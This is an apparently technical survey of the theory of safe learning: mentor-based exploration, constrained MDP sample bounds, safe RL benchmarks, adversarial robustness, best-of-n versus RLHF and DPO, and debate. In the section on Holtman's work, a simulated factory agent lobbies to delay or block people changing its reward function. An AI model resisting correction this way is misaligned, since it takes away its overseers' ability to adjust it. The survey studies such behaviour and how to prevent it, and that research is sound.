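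Discounting creates a similar tension inside the theory, because the limit concerns the distant future, which discounting gives little weight. At a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 500 makes up less than 1% of the weight in an agent's value at the start. Two agents could therefore differ enormously over the first 500 steps and still have the same limit. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and would prefer guarantees for finite times, but they think these are probably impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions.

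### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, to avoid the problem their theorem identifies. Mentee never explores on its own. The more it expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to a mentor, who chooses the next action. When it keeps control, it does whatever it currently believes will earn the most reward. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

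They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers at least five moves from the start, which paid out 1 point 75% of the time. Each square had a 20% chance of being a trap, which took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor had the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than this mentor and more than three agents guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

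The experiment shows that a poor mentor can be enough, provided it knows what to avoid. But Mentee was the only learner with a mentor, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from its rule for deferring and how much from access to a mentor that knew where the traps were. Deferring on one step in fifteen may also be a lot of work for a human mentor. The guarantee gives no rate, and it makes only the exploration safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalize badly and destroy itself.

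### What asking for help costs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives rates for this idea. Each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of those chances. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and the goal is for it to ask less and less often.

An agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where an answer in one region gives no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks gets no answer in most regions and has to guess there.

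The guarantee requires that the mentor's policy belong to a class an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic, and that advice carry over between similar situations. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries much the same risk as a 3.1 mm spot. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks the mentor for help whenever the mentor hasn't already recommended its proposed action in a similar enough situation. As the planned number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero, and so does its extra chance of catastrophe over the whole period compared with the mentor.

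*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. It compares the agent with the mentor on the mentor's own path, so an agent that traps itself at the first step while the mentor keeps earning reward has a regret of $T-1$. An irreparable mistake can lose the agent up to $T$ points, so if the total chance of such a mistake shrinks as $T$ grows, the expected loss grows more slowly than $T$.

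Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Dividing by $T$ gives an average that falls as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table sets the hidden constants to 1 and ignores logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| $n$ | Average after a million steps | Extra experience needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
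| 1 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 10 | 0.53 | 4 million times |
| 100 | 0.93 | $6 \times 10^{60}$ times |

When each situation is described by ten numbers, which is very few for a robot with a camera, the bound allows the agent to ask on about half of its first million steps. Plaut and colleagues call the growth "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Much of the difficulty arises because the agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking. Plaut and colleagues expect that examples collected beforehand would improve the bounds significantly. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody has.

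*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) drops the mentor and starts with an agent that already has a policy for familiar situations. The agent learns only where it is sure that an error won't be catastrophic. Its regret is sublinear if its inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose actions affect its later inputs.

### Safe from the moment of switch-on

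Some safety properties don't require the agent to learn anything. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) designs an agent whose reward function people can change through an input terminal. An ordinary agent would have a reason to interfere with the terminal, since a change might lower its reward. Holtman adds a balancing term that exactly offsets the difference in expected reward between the old and new functions, so the agent is indifferent to who controls the terminal.

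This indifference follows from how the agent calculates its choices, whatever its model of the world contains, so it holds even at the first step, when the model may be random. A rule such as "never break a vase" can't hold perfectly that early, because the agent doesn't yet know which of its movements break vases. Holtman concedes that the new agent "may not be very capable otherwise" and would typically receive its first training in a simulation. An agent that is safe from the moment it is switched on therefore still takes as long as before to become useful.

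The property also has drawbacks. In Holtman's simulations, an agent runs a car factory and earns more reward for petrol cars than for electric ones, until people change its reward to favour electric cars. Without the balancing term, the agent lobbies to delay the change, and with enough influence it prevents it altogether. The term stops the lobbying, but it also makes the agent plan as if the change will never come. In one run, the agent stops production for a step, giving up ten petrol cars, to build machinery that it never uses. In another, it skips maintenance on the electric production line, which breaks down at step 10, leaving the factory idle. Holtman fixes the second problem by penalising the agent for losing the ability to make electric cars, but this works only because the designer foresaw that the factory would need that ability.

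The agent with the balancing term was also not indifferent in every case. It lobbied at some intermediate levels of influence when people could also sabotage the petrol machinery.

### When a limit theorem is good evidence

A limit theorem can rule out a permanent penalty, under its assumptions and relative to the policy it uses for comparison. A developer who knows that the penalty is temporary can hope to shorten it. In Langlois and Everitt's supervisor task, by contrast, no amount of extra data would have removed the safer learners' penalty.

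The developer needs the rate and the constants to work out how long the penalty lasts, and Ebtekar and Cohen give both. Real rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of $-L$ is possible, which makes it wary of anything new. It hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls too low, and also at random times on a fixed schedule. The schedule implies that, at a discount factor of 0.99, random handovers alone leave the mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

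The bound on lost performance is looser. It limits the sum of the squared gaps between the agent's value and the mentor's. For a single mentor, the terms that dominate are

$$\left[\,4(L+2)^2 \ln\frac{1}{w} + 6(L+1)^2\right] T^{2/3},$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true environment. No gap can exceed 1, so the sum can't exceed $T$ in any case. With $L = 10$ and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the full bound drops below $T$ only after about $6 \times 10^{16}$ steps. At a million steps a second, that is some 2,000 years. The agent might do far better than its bound, but the theorem gives no assurance of it.

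Because of the constants, extra safety also takes more steps. The agent is sure not to cause a given kind of event before a mentor does if $L$ is large enough, and the required $L$ doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event. Since the bound grows with $L^2$ and the average falls as $T^{-1/3}$, each doubling multiplies the steps needed to guarantee the same average by about 64.

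The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also avoids some harmless actions that no mentor has taken. The bound doesn't include what it loses this way, however long it runs. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent, if its mentors are human, may never achieve a result that requires more than human skill.

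## How much more data does a safe learner need?

The amount of extra data depends on whether the learner may slightly exceed its safety limit. If it may, it needs about as much data as a learner with no limit. If its final policy must stay within the limit, in the worst case it can need four times as much data or thousands of times as much, depending on how far within the limit a policy can stay. These results apply to constrained Markov decision processes and, unlike most limit theorems, include convergence rates.

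### Adding a safety limit

In a constrained MDP, each action has a reward and a safety cost, which measures harm or risk, and the average total safety cost must stay within a limit. Suppose the courier robot works in shifts of 20 runs. Each yard crossing adds 1 to its safety cost because of the forklifts, the corridor adds nothing, and the owner sets a limit of 10 per shift. The robot does best by crossing on half its runs, which earns 140 points a shift. Without the limit, it would always cross and earn 160.

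The robot loses those 20 points a shift no matter how much it learns. The theorems leave out this loss because they compare a learner with the best policy that stays within the limit.

Tasks in this setting come in episodes of $H$ steps, after which everything starts afresh. An episode could be one shift, with each run counted as a step. (Starting afresh rules out permanent damage, so the theorems don't address the robot in the drain.) Write $V_r^\pi$ for the average total reward of a policy $\pi$ over an episode, $V_c^\pi$ for its average total safety cost, and $b$ for the limit. The problem is

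$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le b.$$

Let $V_r^*$ be the reward of the best policy within the limit and $\varepsilon$ the error we are willing to accept. Researchers use two standards for the policy that a learner returns:

- Relaxed feasibility allows small violations: $V_r^\pi \ge V_r^* - \varepsilon$ and $V_c^\pi \le b + \varepsilon$.
- Strict feasibility allows none: $V_r^\pi \ge V_r^* - \varepsilon$ and $V_c^\pi \le b$.

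Even the strict standard limits only the average. If a robot tosses a coin before each shift to decide whether to cross the yard on all 20 runs or on none, it averages 10 crossings per shift. That meets a limit of 10 exactly, though the robot makes 20 crossings on about half its shifts.

The safety margin, or Slater constant, measures how far below the limit the safest available policy stays:

$$\zeta = b - \min_\pi V_c^\pi.$$

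The courier's safest policy is to take the corridor every time, which has zero cost, so the margin is $\zeta = 10$. If a few forklifts also used the corridor and each run there had a cost of 0.4, the safest policy would have a cost of 8 a shift and the margin would be 2. At 0.475 a run, the margin would be only 0.5.

### The price of allowing no violations

The best current bounds for a learner that gathers its own data come from Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. Their learner knows the rewards and safety costs, each between 0 and 1 per step, but not the chances of moving between states. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of episodes it needs is

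$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \text{ with small violations allowed,} \qquad \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right) \text{ with none allowed.}$$

The mark over the $O$ means that the expression omits logarithms as well as constants.

The first expression matches the known lower bound for learning with no safety limit. In the worst case, then, a safe learner that is allowed small violations needs no more episodes than an unconstrained one, up to the omitted factors.

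The second expression divided by the first is $H^2/\zeta^2$. The table gives this ratio for episodes of 20 steps. The last column assumes 10 states, 2 actions and $\varepsilon = 1$ (5% of the largest possible reward), with the omitted factors set to 1. Under the same assumptions, a learner that may commit small violations needs 160,000 episodes.

| Safety margin $\zeta$ | Ratio $H^2/\zeta^2$ | Episodes with no violation allowed |
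|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 640,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 16 million |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 256 million |

The two bounds have different constants and logarithmic factors, so the true ratio could be several times higher or lower. The bounds also describe the worst case over every task of that size, and the courier's task is much easier than most. The table is mainly useful for showing that halving the margin quadruples the data.

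In the proof, the ratio comes from how precisely each learner must estimate safety cost. A learner can only estimate a policy's safety cost, so to be sure of respecting the limit $b$, it must aim for $b - \Delta$. It can always do that by mixing the best policy with the safest one. The safest policy is $\zeta$ below the limit, so the learner must use it in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes, and each of those episodes can lose up to $H$ in reward. To keep the loss within $\varepsilon/2$, $\Delta$ can be at most $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$. The relaxed learner has a slack of $\varepsilon/2$, which is $H/\zeta$ times wider. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the safe learner needs $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as much data to be $H/\zeta$ times as precise.

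With a margin of 2, for example, the strict learner must aim just 0.05 below the limit, so it has to measure safety costs precisely enough to detect a difference that small.

A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved that in the worst case any algorithm that meets the strict standard needs at least on the order of

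$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

samples. Their setting is different. Tasks run forever with a discount factor $\gamma$, and the learner has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state without having to get there first. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of the episode length $H$. Liu and colleagues convert the bound to episodes on that basis and point out that having to gather data in person can't make learning easier, since anyone with a simulator could imitate such a learner. In the simulator setting too, the relaxed standard costs no more than unconstrained learning.

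For tasks judged by average reward per step, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also gives an upper bound for strict feasibility that grows as $1/\zeta^2$ as the margin $\zeta$ shrinks. Adding limits may also increase the data needed. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) present an algorithm whose data requirement grows in proportion to the number of limits $d$ under the relaxed standard and to $d^3$ under the strict one. Compared with one limit, five would multiply the first bound by 5 and the second by 125. Both are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need less data.

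A designer who doesn't know the margin can use Vaswani and colleagues' method to estimate it to within a factor of 2, but the number of samples needed for this also grows as $1/\zeta^2$.

The strict standard also takes more computation. Liu and colleagues' algorithm sets a penalty per unit of safety cost, finds the policy that earns the most reward after subtracting the penalty, raises the penalty if that policy exceeds the limit, and repeats. With constants set to 1 and the same task as in the table, the proof requires 160,000 rounds per episode under the relaxed standard. Under the strict standard, it requires 4 million rounds at a margin of 2 and about a billion at a margin of 0.5.

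Neither bound covers a rule such as "never hit anyone", which sets the limit at zero. Safety costs can't be negative, so even a perfectly safe policy has a margin of zero, which makes the strict bound infinite.

### Violations during learning

"No violation" describes only the final policy. During learning, Liu and colleagues' algorithm is designed to underestimate how unsafe unfamiliar actions are so that it will try them. This is the standard way to make a learner explore, but it makes the robot least cautious about the actions it has tried least often.

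They do bound the total violation during learning, but they add up the signed differences between cost and limit, so safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. Suppose the limit is 10 yard crossings a shift, and the courier makes 20 in each of the first 100 shifts and none in the next 100. It is 10 over the limit in each of the first 100 shifts and 10 under in each of the others, so the total violation is zero. A stricter measure, which Liu and colleagues credit to earlier work, counts only the excesses and would give 1,000.

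The cancelling also occurs in the policy that the algorithm returns, which is a mixture of all the policies it ran while learning. Before each episode, it picks one of them at random. In the courier's case, half the time it would pick the policy that crosses on every run. The average is exactly at the limit, and the strict standard requires only that. This may be acceptable if the safety cost is tyre wear, but probably not if it is the risk of running somebody over.

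### Staying within the limit from the first episode

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, set a much stricter safety requirement. With high probability, their learner must keep its cost, averaged over chance events, within the limit in every episode of exploration, so a low-cost episode can't offset one that exceeds the limit. They study reward-free learning, in which an agent first explores without any reward and must then be able to find a good policy for any reward and safety limit it is given.

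Because a learner that knows nothing can't be sure of exploring safely, Huang and colleagues assume that it starts with a baseline policy that is known to be safe, such as the rule-based controller that a company already uses. They scale costs so that no episode can total more than 1, call the limit $\tau$, and require the baseline to stay at least $\kappa$ below it. Their algorithm, SWEET, then repeats four steps:

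1. Run the current policy for an episode, starting with the baseline, and record what happens.
2. Update a model of the environment, and compute for every policy an upper bound on how wrong the model could be about it.
3. Add that bound to the baseline's estimated cost. If the total comes within $\kappa/2$ of the limit, the model is still too crude, and only the baseline may run next. Otherwise, allow every policy whose estimated cost plus possible error is within the limit.
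4. From the allowed policies, choose the one about which the model is most uncertain. Stop when even that uncertainty is small.

The learner tries a policy only once the data show that it would be safe even if the model had the largest plausible error.

The title of the paper suggests that this caution is almost free. For tasks with a finite number of states, the bound without any safety limit is about $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With safe exploration it becomes

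$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is now the safety margin on the scale from 0 to 1. The number of episodes grows with the number of states and actions, the episode length and the required accuracy just as it did before, and that is what "nearly no additional" refers to. But the whole expression has a new factor of $1/\Delta^2$, which Huang and colleagues themselves call a "blow-up factor". For the courier, $\Delta$ is $\zeta/H$, so the factor equals $H^2/\zeta^2$ and takes the same values as in the table: 4, 100 and 1,600. If the finished policy must also meet a new safety limit with its own narrow margin, the square of that margin goes into the denominator too. Two margins of 0.1 would multiply the bound by 10,000.

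I read the title as a statement about how the amount of extra data grows with the size of the task. For a fixed task with a narrow margin, the theorem allows for a very large amount of extra data. It doesn't prove that a safe learner needs that much, because Huang and colleagues give no matching lower bound.

The version for very large state spaces is more sensitive to the baseline. Its algorithm must take some purely random actions, and to stay safe it takes them with a probability of only $\kappa/6$ at two steps in an episode. As a result, $1/\kappa^2$ multiplies the main term of the bound instead of appearing in a separate term.

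### How long the baseline runs alone

At first the model is too crude for step 3 to allow anything but the baseline, so the courier would take the corridor on every run, as if it had no ability to learn. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of such episodes is at most

$$\frac{2^{14}e^3\,\beta\,HSA\,\log(N+1)}{\kappa^2},$$

where $N$ is the maximum number of episodes and $\beta$ is another factor that grows with the number of states and the logarithm of $N$. The constant is correct. Their proof shows that $n$ baseline episodes must satisfy $n\kappa/2 \le 64\sqrt{e^3 n\,\beta HSA\log(N+1)}$, and solving for $n$ gives $128^2e^3$, or $2^{14}e^3$, which is about 330,000.

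For 10 states, 2 actions, 20 steps and a baseline margin of 0.1, that comes to 13 billion episodes before multiplying by $\beta$ and the logarithm, which are both larger than 1. At one episode a second, this would take more than 400 years.

This number is an upper bound, not a forecast, because each step of the proof replaces a quantity with a larger one that is easier to handle. For instance, the proof rounds $1 + e$, about 3.7, up to 4, and the factor $e^3$ comes from bounding how small errors could compound over an episode in the worst case. The real phase might last a few hundred episodes. The theorem shows that the phase ends and that a safer baseline shortens the bound. Doubling $\kappa$ cuts the bound to a quarter, ignoring logarithmic factors.

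The cost of this phase to the company depends on how much the baseline earns. If the baseline is the controller that the company would otherwise have used, the company loses nothing compared with its present position but waits longer for the improvement.

### Finding the threshold

In a simpler problem, learning where the limit lies can itself use up trials. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, consider a scientist who wants to find the most effective of several drugs. A higher dose works better but has stronger side effects, and the scientist may give only safe doses. In their simplest model, each unit of drug $i$ adds a benefit of $\theta_i$ and a side effect of $\mu_i$.

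In the ordinary version of the problem, the number of trials needed to rule out drug $i$ is proportional to $1/\Delta_i^2$, where $\Delta_i$ is here the gap between that drug and the best one. When the largest safe doses are unknown, the lower bound becomes proportional to

$$\frac{1 + \theta_{*}^2/\mu_{*}^2 + \theta_i^2/\mu_i^2}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where the star marks the best drug. If the best drug has a benefit-to-side-effect ratio of 3 and its rival a ratio of 2, the numerator is $1 + 9 + 4 = 14$. The scientist needs about 14 times as many trials for the same gap, and 13 of those 14 parts go on finding out how high each dose can safely go. The bound holds even for a scientist who may use every safe dose from the start without being told that these doses are safe. So most of the extra trials don't come from having to raise the dose cautiously. They come from the question itself, since nobody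 can say which drug is best at its highest safe dose without knowing what that dose is.

Wang and colleagues' algorithm tries only doses it has verified as safe. It needs about the same number of trials, ignoring constants, logarithms and terms that matter less when the gap is small.

### Measured learning curves

Experiments can show what happens at ordinary training lengths. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks, robots move to targets or push objects while avoiding hazards. OpenAI tested two standard algorithms that ignore safety cost, PPO and TRPO, and versions of both that add an adjustable penalty for it (Lagrangian methods). It also tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep safety cost within a limit at every update. It plotted each method's reward and safety cost during training.

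The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, reports that the unconstrained algorithms earned more reward by taking unsafe actions, while the constrained ones earned less and had lower safety costs. The difference was greatest for a four-legged robot. Standard algorithms taught it to walk, but the constrained methods, which could solve tasks with simpler robots, struggled when it had to learn to walk and stay safe at once. Among the constrained methods, the simple Lagrangian ones did better than CPO, which surprised OpenAI and reversed an earlier finding.

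Later suites compare methods more systematically. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) covers 40 navigation tasks and 6 in which a robot must keep its speed down. It reports each constrained method's reward as a fraction of PPO's and its safety cost as a multiple of the limit, so scores of 0.6 and 0.9 mean that a method earned 60% of PPO's reward and used 90% of the permitted cost. *GUARD* (2023) uses TRPO as its baseline in the same way and finds that constrained methods reduce safety cost more than unconstrained ones.

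However, a gap in reward at equal training steps doesn't measure how much extra data a safe learner needs, because part of the gap is permanent. If two courier robots learned instantly, one with the limit of 10 crossings and one without, their curves would still differ by 20 points a shift, or 12.5%. The rest of the gap comes from slower learning and would close with more training. To separate the two parts, a researcher would have to train until both curves flattened or work out the best reward possible within the limit, which nobody knows in a complex simulation. The unconstrained curve is also a doubtful baseline, because nobody would be willing to deploy the robot that produced it.

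The usual scores leave out harm during training as well. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues had proposed a third measure, the average cost over all of training. Two methods with the same final scores can differ greatly on this measure, because one may have had thousands more collisions during training. Those collisions only waste time in a simulator, but on a factory floor they could be the largest cost of training.

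The hardest setting is a limit of zero, where the strict theorem gives no finite bound. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares its own method with ten constrained algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all ten with a cost tolerance of zero. It picks the best value on each measure only from methods with a positive reward and a safety probability of at least 50%, which is a very low threshold for a robot that is supposed never to cause harm.

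### Robust image classifiers

Research on image classifiers shows the same split between finite and infinite data. An attacker can often make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Adversarial training defends against this by training the classifier on such altered images, but it tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary ones.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) showed that training for robustness can reduce accuracy even when a classifier could be both robust and accurate, so the proposed conflict between the two goals can't explain every such loss. In the paper's example, the right answer rises with the input like a shallow staircase, and small changes to the input stay on the same step. An ordinary learner with a few data points fits a nearly straight line, which is roughly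 right everywhere. A robust learner must also keep its answer level around each point. It gets those steps right but misjudges the overall rise, so it makes larger errors where it has no data. With unlimited data, both learners recover the whole staircase and the gap in accuracy disappears, but the gap remains at realistic sample sizes.

In a follow-up paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan and colleagues analysed the effect in linear regression. They also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and found that the accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the training set grew. Because the loss of accuracy came from a shortage of data, they looked for a way to add more without the expense of human labelling. They used an ordinary classifier to label additional images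 and trained the robust one on those as well, which improved both accuracy and robustness.

Larger models and more data have reduced the loss of accuracy but not removed it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 improves with larger models and more synthetic training images. Their best classifier was right on about 94% of ordinary images and 74% of attacked ones. The best non-robust classifiers are right on close to 100% of ordinary images. From the trend, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%, and that getting far beyond their own result by scale alone would be impractical.

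They estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images would also level off near 90%. Some of the attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. No amount of data could make a classifier right about those images, because the benchmark's definition of robustness still counts the original label as correct.

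## What do the equivalence results for language models promise?

The equivalence theorems guarantee that two procedures will give nearly the same results once some quantity is large enough, such as the length of an answer, the number of human comparisons or the amount of evidence about what causes harm. In several of these theorems, both procedures are safety methods, so a developer can pick the cheaper one but still doesn't know how either compares with doing no safety work.

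### Two ways to steer a model

Developers often start with a reference model, which writes fluently but sometimes unacceptably, and a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers to the same question from the unchanged reference model and returns the one with the highest score. The other common method retrains the reference model with reinforcement learning to produce higher-scoring answers, and limits or penalizes how far it drifts from the original.

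The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the reference model gives answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the steered model gives it with probability $\pi(y)$, the divergence is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Suppose the reference model is rude in half its answers, and the steered model is never rude but otherwise identical. The divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural).

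In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) take a small divergence to imply that the steered model has kept most of the reference model's abilities. This makes divergence a rough proxy for the performance tax. It is rough because a tiny, well-aimed change can substantially alter a model's behaviour with very little divergence, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

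If each nat of drift costs a penalty of $\beta$, the best possible steered model is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-n approaches this optimum as answers get longer. Let $m$ be the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer and $\delta$ the divergence allowed per token. If $n = e^{m\delta}$, then

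$$\lim_{m\to\infty} \frac{1}{m}\, D(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi^*) = 0,$$

where $\pi_n$ is the distribution of answers that best-of-n returns. The proof first shows that the mix of tokens in the winning answer settles on the optimum's mix, so both methods earn the same reward per token. It then uses the fact that only one distribution earns the best reward within the divergence limit. Any method that stays within the limit and earns almost as much must be close to it.

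The theorem assumes that the model draws each of the $m$ tokens independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is a sum of scores for single tokens. Only the gap per token is guaranteed to shrink to zero as $m$ grows. The total gap could still grow as $\sqrt{m}$, which would be 100 nats at 10,000 tokens.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, October 2026) removed the result's least realistic assumption by extending it to models whose next token depends on a fixed amount of preceding text. The reward must still be a sum of scores for separate stretches of text, so it can't capture much that people care about, such as whether a conclusion follows from a premise three pages earlier.

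The two methods can agree closely long before the limit. Yang and colleagues generated random models and rewards with vocabularies of more than 1,000 tokens, and the gap stayed within 0.01 nats for every $n$ up to 1,000. For answers one token long, Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that an exact match requires a continuous range of answers, which no real vocabulary has. But in an example with 100 equally likely words and $n = 10$, the gap calculated from their formula is only about 0.00002 nats.

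### Sixty thousand answers to keep one

In the limit where the methods become equal, best-of-n needs too many samples to run. One of Yang and colleagues' examples allows 0.11 nats per token. At that rate, a 10-token answer needs about 3 samples, a 100-token answer about 60,000, and a 1,000-token answer about $6 \times 10^{47}$.

For a given $n$, researchers had long calculated the divergence of best-of-n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$:

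| Samples per answer | Divergence by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, so best-of-n needs at least 60,000 samples per question to reach 10 nats, while a retrained model needs only one. With some reference models, best-of-n would need more samples or never reach 10 nats. With the half-rude reference model, for example, it gives a rude answer with probability $1/2^n$, and its divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats however large $n$ gets.

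In practice, best-of-n seldom needs tens of thousands of samples. Beirami and colleagues found very good trade-offs between quality and divergence with fewer than 1,000. Gao and colleagues and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also report that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n. So if a retrained model has drifted 10 nats, a developer can't conclude that best-of-n would need 60,000 samples to match its quality.

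The theorem also takes the reward as given, while a real reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized against a smaller model, the score from the larger model first rose and then fell. That score peaked higher with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, so the supposedly equivalent methods differed on the measure that stood in for human judgement.

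### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without training a separate reward model. Both it and the two-stage method start from pairs of answers that people have compared. The standard assumption is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

The two-stage method fits a reward model to these choices and then uses reinforcement learning. DPO rearranges the formula for the best steered model into

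$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Only differences in reward affect people's choices, so the unknown $Z$ cancels. The developer can adjust the language model directly until the rewards it implies predict those choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported results similar to or better than those of existing methods, with almost no tuning.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) identifies when the two-stage method and DPO are equal. Both reach the best policy with unlimited data if the reward model and the language model are each flexible enough to represent the right answer. If the language model isn't flexible enough, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. DPO has that advantage when the reward model is the one that isn't flexible enough. Unlimited data can't close either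 gap. Reward models are often smaller than the language models they train. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a language model with 175 billion.

With finite data, the methods can perform differently even when both models are flexible enough. In Shi and colleagues' example, a model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons (now the size of the dataset), DPO's error in estimating the reward is on the order of $d/n$. Because few features matter, training a reward model can reduce the error to about $k \log d / n$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, with constants set to 1, DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons for the same error.

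The method that achieves this advantage must enforce a hard limit on the number of features, which may make it too slow to run. The computationally efficient alternative has a weaker guarantee of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only once $n$ is around $d^2$, here a million comparisons, and at that point the efficient method's guarantee is 0.008 and DPO's is 0.001. The theorem therefore establishes the data saving only for the method with the hard limit.

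The experiments are more encouraging for separate reward models, which learned the preferences better than DPO when data were scarce. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of how good or how safe answers were.

This is slightly puzzling, because passing the comparisons through a reward model can only lose information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested several explanations and found most support for one that depends on good answers being easier to recognize than to produce. Where that holds, a simple reward model is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by some simple standard.

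### Debate before a limited judge

Best-of-n and DPO both depend on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Debate is a proposed training method for work that is too long or difficult for people to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judges a small part of the argument, and training rewards the winner. The original 2018 version assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

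Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, replaced that assumption with a bound on the honest debater's work. Suppose checking a legal contract in full would take $T$ steps. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a single alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater can always win with work on the order of $T \log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant as $T$ grows. For a million steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the debater might do about 20 times the work of the task itself, ignoring constant factors.

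People don't always agree about a step, so the researchers also allow for random variation in human judgement. The number of judgements then grows as $K^2$, where $K$ limits how far the final answer can shift when the individual judgements shift slightly. When a debater challenges a step, the printed protocol has the judge collect $192\,d^2 \log 100$ answers, with $d = 150K$. At $K = 1$ this is still a constant, but it comes to about 20 million human judgements for one step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, so the figure isn't a forecast.

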